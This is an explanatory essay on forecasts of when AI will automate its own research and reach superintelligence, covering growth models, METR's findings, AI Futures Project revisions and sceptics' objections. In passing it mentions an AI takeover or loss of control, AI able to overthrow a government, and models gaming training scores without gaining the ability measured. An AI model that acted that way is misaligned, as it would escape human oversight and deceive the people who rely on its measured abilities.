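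The 9% is probably too high. The authors think the staff overestimated their gain, and engineers' work is only part of what research needs. But the 15% threshold depends on *r*, and falls to about 7% if efficiency really grows tenfold a year. The conclusion that the loop is too weak would then depend entirely on how much the staff overestimated their gain. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two co-authors who work there call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

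The calculation also leaves out money. The leading companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips. This second feedback loop would strengthen the first, although data centres take longer to build than software takes to copy.

Acceleration could also be brief. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. AI is likely to improve such easily measured parts of the system first, and progress would slow again once the remaining parts became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, than for the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on.

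### Harder ideas and weaker returns

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who use spending data to question whether an explosion is likely. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fit a model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which in their view makes an explosion less likely.

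In the growth model, Garicano and Imas's finding means that *β* is above 0. The chip industry shows that *r* can still be far above 1. But if researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips, a *β* above 0 is enough to rule out a software explosion. How much the finding proves therefore depends largely on *σ*, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine precisely.

Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be a little less than twice as strong, though they count all of the gain that staff reported. Naam expects AI to do AI research autonomously at some point, but he thinks it would still face diminishing returns, and that progress would not keep accelerating without a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his case was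 that AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up, but METR's November finding about Anthropic has since weakened that part.

Naam's argument about large groups of AI agents has held up better. The *r* model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles a company's research effort, apart from the duplication that *λ* allows for. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* compares this assumption with experiments in which many agents work on the same problem. Extra agents helped groups solve many problems faster but did much less to help them solve harder ones, and the gains often shrank quickly. If AI research is similar, *λ* could be far lower than the optimistic models assume. Naam admits that there are few such experiments, and he has to extrapolate from small groups to millions or billions of agents. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay on the website Interconnects,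 also predicts that repetition and waste will increase as companies add agents and compute, and that the trend will be closer to linear than exponential.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds the comparison with mathematics more promising. Smith quotes him as saying that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that its results are just as easy to check. He also calculates that an AI researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

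That multiple measures a single jump in research effort and is little help in estimating *r*. If chips and labour matter equally and *σ* is 1, 50 times the labour gives about 7 times the research effort. Progress would speed up greatly at first, then accelerate or fade depending on the same returns as before. If Patel is right that AI research is easy to check, that would matter more, because AI could keep learning to do research better. But models did poorly in METR's tests of open-ended research, which suggests that the claim is only partly right.

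### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra of METR published the most dramatic of the 2026 arguments, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR's report on Anthropic. She did not work on the report and was giving her own view. Cotra (2026) starts from the finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and infers from it how much AI must be helping the company's researchers.

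Since the growth of training compute had not sped up, algorithms must have been improving at more than twice the old rate, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and *σ* is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She estimates that labour increased about 10 times, with a wide margin of error.

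Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside. Her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, but the match is only mild support because her figure depends on squaring an uncertain number.

She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. The "naive extrapolation", in the words of her subtitle, "implies superintelligence within a year". As a simplified example, suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles each time AI advances by what used to be a year's worth of progress. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after it three months, the one after that six weeks, and the total never exceeds 12 months. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth of progress, the limit is 24 months. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten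 years' worth of progress takes five years.

Lifland and colleagues report a similar result from Tom Davidson, whose simple model gives superintelligence in around a year. That result assumes that software improvements alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

Cotra's figures do not imply a self-sustaining loop under Cunningham and colleagues' formula. Anthropic's version of the index rose at about 29 points a year during the faster period. If AI gave researchers no help at the start of that year and made them ten times as productive by the end, each point would have raised research effort by about 8%, counting the whole gain as research effort. The figure falls to about 4% if experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes. Both are well below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop. At a constant 4% or 8%, progress would stay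 fast but would not keep accelerating. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch's may not use identical units, and because much of the gain may have come in the last few months of the year, when each point would have been worth more.

### The assumption that separates them

All of these writers except Patel explicitly accept that ideas get harder to find, and Cotra builds it into her estimate. They differ mainly over how much extra research each gain in AI ability will bring. Naam and the economists work from the loop's present strength or its recent average, while Cotra's extrapolation depends on the loop continuing to strengthen. METR's note on the economists' paper identifies this link, from more capable models to faster progress in algorithms, as the most uncertain one.

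There are good reasons to expect self-improvement to strengthen for a while. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each recent point on the index must have added more to research than earlier points did. The reason may be that, under the formula for unautomated tasks, going from automating half the tasks to 90% raises the ceiling on research 25-fold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another hundredfold.

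The same reasoning shows why the strength might later fall. Once AI can do nearly every task, people no longer limit the pace of research, but the supply of chips for experiments may. Companies have also been able to give AI systems that do research a growing share of the chips they already own. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started very small, and it cannot grow 100-fold again once it passes 1%. According to Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), some people at other AI companies made a related objection to METR's report, arguing that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute that is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute answers part of this objection, but it does not cover the chips that run AI systems doing research.

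The strongest case for superintelligence by 2028 therefore requires the loop to become two to four times as strong as these rough figures suggest, before a shortage of chips or something else weakens it. Superintelligence by 2040 requires much less. Smith, who takes no side on whether an explosion will happen, expects AI to surpass people in most areas within a fairly small number of years even at its current steady pace.

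## How the short forecasts are built and why they moved

Forecasters have to turn their view of how strongly AI speeds up its own development into a date. The AI Futures Project publishes its model for doing this, the numbers its forecasters put in, and the places where they overrule the result. This makes its forecasts the easiest of the short ones to examine.

In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, released in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said in Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The scenario moves faster than the group's own median forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they worked on the scenario,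 and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

### From present models to an automated coder

The group's current model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. The main unknown is how much effective compute an automated coder would need. At first the group estimated this from METR's time horizons alone. In August 2026 it added two other methods, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

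Their favourite replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Then:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the target date at May 2028. The table keeps the target at 20 and shows how the date changes with other inputs the authors discuss.

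| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in METR's programmer study) | 5 months | May 2029 |

Even large disagreements about present uplift therefore move the date by less than two years if growth stays exponential. But the growth rate is partly a matter of opinion. Kokotajlo chose 5 months instead of the 3.5 in the data partly because Lifland and Greenblatt felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

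The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, and choose their inputs to reflect that.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the date is right.

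### From coding to all white-collar work

An automated coder becomes a superhuman AI researcher when it also has enough research taste. The model requires estimates of how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and of how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. Lifland raised both estimates in August because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified. Models did much worse in METR's tests of open-ended research, so the estimates for research taste are among the model's least secure inputs.

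After that, automated research speeds up progress, much as in the economists' growth model, until the AI reaches the level of top experts in every field. The August version added a delay because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm. This delay makes a very fast jump to superintelligence less likely.

Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved his date for the automated coder later, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, but made progress after that point faster, because AI might also automate chip design and production. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. In a quarter of his simulations, he also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, in case research has slow steps that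 the model leaves out.

The three forecasters' August medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A headline that gives a single date as "the model's" omits most of this disagreement and uncertainty.

### The record of revisions

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
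|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (most likely year 2027) |
| 2025, alongside the *AI 2027* model | Lifland | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an automated coder | 2030 (the model gave December 2028) |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | Strong AGI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
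| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| Before METR's report | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | All authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

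Only rows with the same milestone and forecaster are directly comparable. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder about two years earlier. He did so before METR published its report on the pace of Anthropic's research. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Some of the earlier figures are ambiguous because the authors had not agreed before August whether their dates allowed for government intervention.

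The late-2025 shift to later dates came mainly from a new model. The AI Futures Project said its December version put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one, in significant part because the project expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Progress also seemed slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the forecasters as "backpedaling". By August 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

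### The dispute over the 2025 model

In 2025, a pseudonymous writer, titotal, published the most detailed critique of the original model. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, titotal argued that the model's parameters had too little basis, and described at least six other stories that fit the same data.

Much of the argument concerned super-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The table shows why this assumption matters so much by giving the number of months a trend would take if the first doubling takes four months.

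| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 7 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 28 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 21 months | 35 months |
| 20% shorter | 16 months | 20 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so it passes any target before then. The forecast date then depends largely on the forecaster's opinion about how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and a few years of noisy data cannot distinguish a slightly curved trend from a straight one.

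The authors accepted some of titotal's points and agreed to change the model. They denied that the criticism overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to produce a better forecast. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised titotal's work as the kind of detailed engagement that improves a model. The August 2026 update conceded more. It said that disagreement about super-exponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and it gave uplift more weight than time horizons, partly because uplift depends less on the curve. This answers the technical objection fairly well, but uplift is much harder to measure.

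### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They counted only the roughly 80% of the acceleration that METR had attributed to AI. Applying the same share to the range that would not have surprised METR gives about 1.2 to 2.6. At 1.7, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

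Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. His inputs show roughly why. At his growth rate, a coding uplift of 2 in August would have reached about 2.5 by November. But a coding uplift speeds up overall progress by much less. If research and training compute contribute equally to progress, and labour and chips contribute equally to research, an overall speed-up of 1.7 needs nearly six times the labour.

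The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more to research than the last | July or December 2027 |
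| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported productivity grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The paired dates reflect different assumptions. Extending the gain per index point gives December if staff reported their productivity accurately, and July if AI did no meaningful research a year earlier. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. But the dates could also be too early, because staff may have overstated their gains and Davidson's model assumes that software progress alone can sustain an explosion. The full model's dates moved later when it also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

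They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions. They also tried to explain why the August model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of them extend data from one company over the same few months.

Filtering the full model keeps only the small minority of simulations that had already produced a large speed-up. When something a model gave less than a 4% chance appears to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may share its error. Treating 1.7 as a known figure would also ignore METR's wide range. A result of 1.2 would have been much less surprising and would have justified a much smaller change in the forecast.

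Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but published a more sceptical analysis, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), on 22 November. Its first objection is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, while people with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts in everything. That step may require data from fields where nobody can collect it quickly. The objection doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, but it means that METR's report gives little support to the 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI.

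He also thinks the authors credit AI with too much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute from its trend level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli tests the reported productivity gains by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies each researcher becomes about 1.3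 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures exclude any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and they come from OpenAI's staff rather than Anthropic's.

Together, his figures for compute and labour explain an acceleration of about 1.4, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. He accepts that AI probably helped more than the OpenAI survey implies. His argument therefore supports an AI contribution smaller than 1.7, but doesn't show that the contribution is small.

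### How reliable is a forecast that keeps moving?

Good forecasts should move in both directions, because someone who expects to push a date later next month should push it later now. The forecasters' mistakes are more worrying, because they concerned the quantity that matters most to the forecast dates. In December 2025 the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, and METR's report suggests that they should have raised it instead.

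The group had little to measure AI's uplift with. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the group's own grading, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of the 65% average. The group replied that revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Nine months after that grading, it judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this swing may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from poor measurement, and the estimate could move back in the next report.

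An older forecast, "bio anchors", failed in a similar way. It estimated the computing power AI would need by comparison with biological brains. Scott Alexander's review, quoted by a reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, said that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%.

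Still, forecasts of slower progress have been less accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts had also been too slow. This record is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously, but it covers capabilities on the way to an automated researcher, and nobody has yet scored a forecast of the automated researcher itself.

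The history supports giving 2027 a substantial probability, with wide uncertainty toward later dates, but it provides little basis for choosing between, say, a 35% and a 65% chance.

### Others who expect it soon

Paul Christiano reached a similar date without publishing a model. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which Patel called "relatively modest timelines" in *Preventing an AI takeover*. In November 2026 he told Patel there was a reasonable chance that within a year companies would produce AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at 1 in 3 if nobody slows development. The two forecasts are worded differently,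 but Christiano's timeline has clearly become much shorter.

He gave his reasons in three public lectures in Toronto that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says he expects AI to start automating AI research as it has begun to automate mathematics. He claims that AI produced more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but added that companies invest far more in automating it.

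Another of his examples is a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI now completes about 40% of them acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier. Two months before the lectures, Christiano put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at 50%. He now puts it at about two-thirds, though he has low confidence in the evidence.

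His widely quoted "coin flip" refers to a different event, an AI takeover if the industry develops AI as fast as it can. He expects the real risk to be much lower because he does not expect development to go that fast, and he calls any such number a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a much wider range in a May 2023 Twitter post, predicting with little confidence that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered, concerns a lower milestone. Some tentative extrapolations in it suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

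Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but he warns against treating 2027 as the baseline. In his review of the November forecasts, he writes that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even though nobody had slowed development. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the date, so he wants plans that would work whether the decisive events came in 2027 or years later.

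## Reasons to expect a longer road

People who expect later dates mostly accept that AI is improving quickly. Some think language models lack an ability that more training will not supply. Others think the hardest abilities are still to come, or that companies cannot keep increasing the money and chips behind recent progress. In 2026, several prominent sceptics moved their dates earlier, usually because they still believed a weakness existed but now expected developers to fix it sooner.

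### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. LeCun has argued in lectures since 2023 that mistakes must therefore accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is:

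(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models trained to reason step by step often notice an error and go back. They now finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, which would be nearly impossible if the formula applied.

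LeCun's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that text leaves out much of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He wants AI to learn a "world model" that would let it predict the effects of an action before taking it. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But the leading systems also learn from images and from practice on computers. So even if predicting text is not enough, LeCun could be wrong about how soon companies will reach human-level intelligence.

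Gary Marcus makes a related argument about reliability. He thinks language models do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He has not changed his mind, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Even rare failures matter in a long job. If any mistake ruins a 50-step job, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, while one at 99.9% finishes 95%.

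Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel in October 2025 that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Self-driving cars were impressive in demonstrations many years before they carried ordinary passengers.

The best recent evidence for this view is that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks, by a rough estimate, barely grew between March and October 2026, even though the 50% horizon more than doubled. This unreliability on longer tasks is a serious obstacle to replacing employees, but a smaller one to automating AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power if someone notices the failure.

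### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), a podcaster, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that language models lack the ability to learn from experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. A new human assistant might have started out worse, but would have learned his preferences within months. The model didn't improve, because it kept nothing from one session to the next except what he wrote into its instructions.

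Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work.

Others made the same diagnosis that year. Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among his reasons for thinking AGI was about a decade away, though he called the problems tractable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they need far more examples to learn something and apply it less widely. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. Both interviews predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence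 of what either man would say now.

Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel keeps most of his earlier diagnosis, repeating that models lack basic learning abilities and are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but it cannot work as his video editor. He now argues that AI only has to become very good at one narrow job, AI research. It could then make as much progress in one year as the field made in the roughly six years between GPT-3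 and GPT-6, and the resulting models would have the missing abilities.

This argument requires AI research to be easy to check. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. A model trained to raise a score tends to find ways to do so without gaining the ability the score was meant to track. Patel replied that the field already has good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

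He also cites a study he funded, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in law or medicine. If so, automated researchers could do it too.

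Patel's reply is strongest on the early stage of training, where prediction of unseen text is easy to measure and has been a good guide for years. It is weaker on learning on the job, the ability he himself found missing. A useful test of that ability would follow a model through months of work with a demanding employer, so AI researchers cannot quickly run thousands of them.

### What evolution made easy

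Ege Erdil has published one of the most detailed cases for later dates. In 2025 he told Patel that AI would need about 30 years to do everything that a person can do remotely. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu gave an estimate about a fifth shorter. The same year, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who were then both researchers at Epoch AI, debated when AI would push economic growth in the United States above 5% a year. Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years, and Barnett expected 10 to 15.

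Erdil started from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, known as Moravec's paradox, that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. Sight, movement and everyday planning have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. People have done advanced mathematics for only a few thousand, too short a time for evolution to have made them good at it. A machine may therefore be able to overtake people at mathematics fairly easily and still be far from matching them at running an errand.

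Erdil supported this by comparing people's abilities. A grandmaster is far better at chess than a casual player, but the two walk and handle objects about equally well. If evolution had perfected a skill, everyone would be good at it, so when people hardly differ in a skill, evolution has probably refined it heavily. Erdil thought this was true of ordinary "agency", which includes keeping a plan on course and noticing when it has stopped making sense.

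He illustrated the missing agency with small puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, a model has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files and is told that if any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too, but the models of the time opened files at random. In another puzzle, finding the password pays $3, but opening each of ten files costs $1. Finding it takes more than five attempts on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models played and lost money.

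Barnett agreed that models got stuck in "dumb loops" when using a web browser, but he thought developers might fix this within a few years. Games, language and mathematics had each looked like a barrier until somebody found the right method and applied enough computing power. Perhaps only one or two barriers were left, such as agency and the ability to combine text with images and sound.

Erdil replied that the previous decade's breakthroughs had required a roughly billionfold increase in computing power. If companies could increase it only another thousandfold by 2030, that might be enough for just one more breakthrough, which might not be in agency. He also expected new obstacles to appear as old ones were overcome, as had happened before.

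Vision is a well-known exception to the evolutionary argument. It is among the oldest abilities in nature, yet recognising objects in photographs was one of the first things modern AI learned to do well. The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard it will be to engineer, because engineers can train a system on billions of examples and aim directly at the result. Moravec's paradox is better at describing which abilities have lagged than at predicting how long they will continue to lag.

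Erdil's argument about plumbers applies less to AI research than to the economy as a whole, because an automated researcher needs some agency but does not need to do physical work. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect AI to do AI research by 2028, but they would have to explain why research requires less everyday judgement than other office work.

### Money, chips and power

Progress could slow even if current methods work. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and Patel argued in 2025 that this could not last beyond 2030 because the world would run short of chips, electricity and money. After that, he thought, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms.

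In its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Erdil co-wrote, Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI found that power and chip production were the tightest limits on scaling, ahead of the supply of data.

| Input | Recent growth | If it continued |
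|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | About fourfold a year | 10,000 times GPT-4's by about 2030, roughly Epoch's limit |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | From about $410 billion in 2025 to a planned $725 billion in 2026 | About $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the US economy |
| Power of the largest AI data centre | About 946 megawatts in September 2026 | With a doubling every year, 5 gigawatts in early 2029 |

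Epoch's highest estimate of the power available at a single site in 2030 was 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies can get around that limit by training one model across several sites. Money looks like the harder limit, because no industry can use a fifth of the economy's output unless its products already earn a comparable amount. AI revenue has grown very fast, so investors may pay for several more years of expansion, but growth has to slow at some point.

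The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" sooner, in "2027+", because he thinks reinforcement learning is very inefficient. He estimated from charts that OpenAI published for an early reasoning model that letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its scores about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning would. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as the rest of training, every further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total computing power needed for training several times over.

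It is too early to tell whether Ord is right, since 2027 has not begun. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at a steady rate up to September 2026, and METR found no significant obstacle at Anthropic for the following 12 months, though with little confidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a slowdown in inputs would matter. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a twelvefold yearly gain. If growth in computing power then falls to 1.5-fold, and the gain from algorithms falls to twofold because researchers can run fewer experiments, the yearly gain is threefold. Progress that used to take one year would take about two and a quarter. If the slowdown began in 2030, an event that the old trend put in 2032 would move to the middle of 2034, and one that it put in 2040 would move to 2052.

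Limits on inputs would not change a forecast of 2028, so they do little to refute the shortest forecasts. But they mean that if AI has not automated its own research by about 2030, that automation may take much longer than the present trend suggests. Patel drew this conclusion in 2025, when he wrote that the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after the end of the decade.

### What happened to the sceptics' hard tests

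In 2026, language models made large gains on several tests that had once seemed to mark their limits. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, is the most relevant because the ARC Prize Foundation designed it to measure how well a system learns something new. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

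Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. This one included features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The gap between the scores suggests that ordinary software can partly make up for models' limited memory. That is evidence against the idea that learning from experience needs a wholly new kind of AI, though remembering the rules of a game for an hour is far easier than learning a profession.

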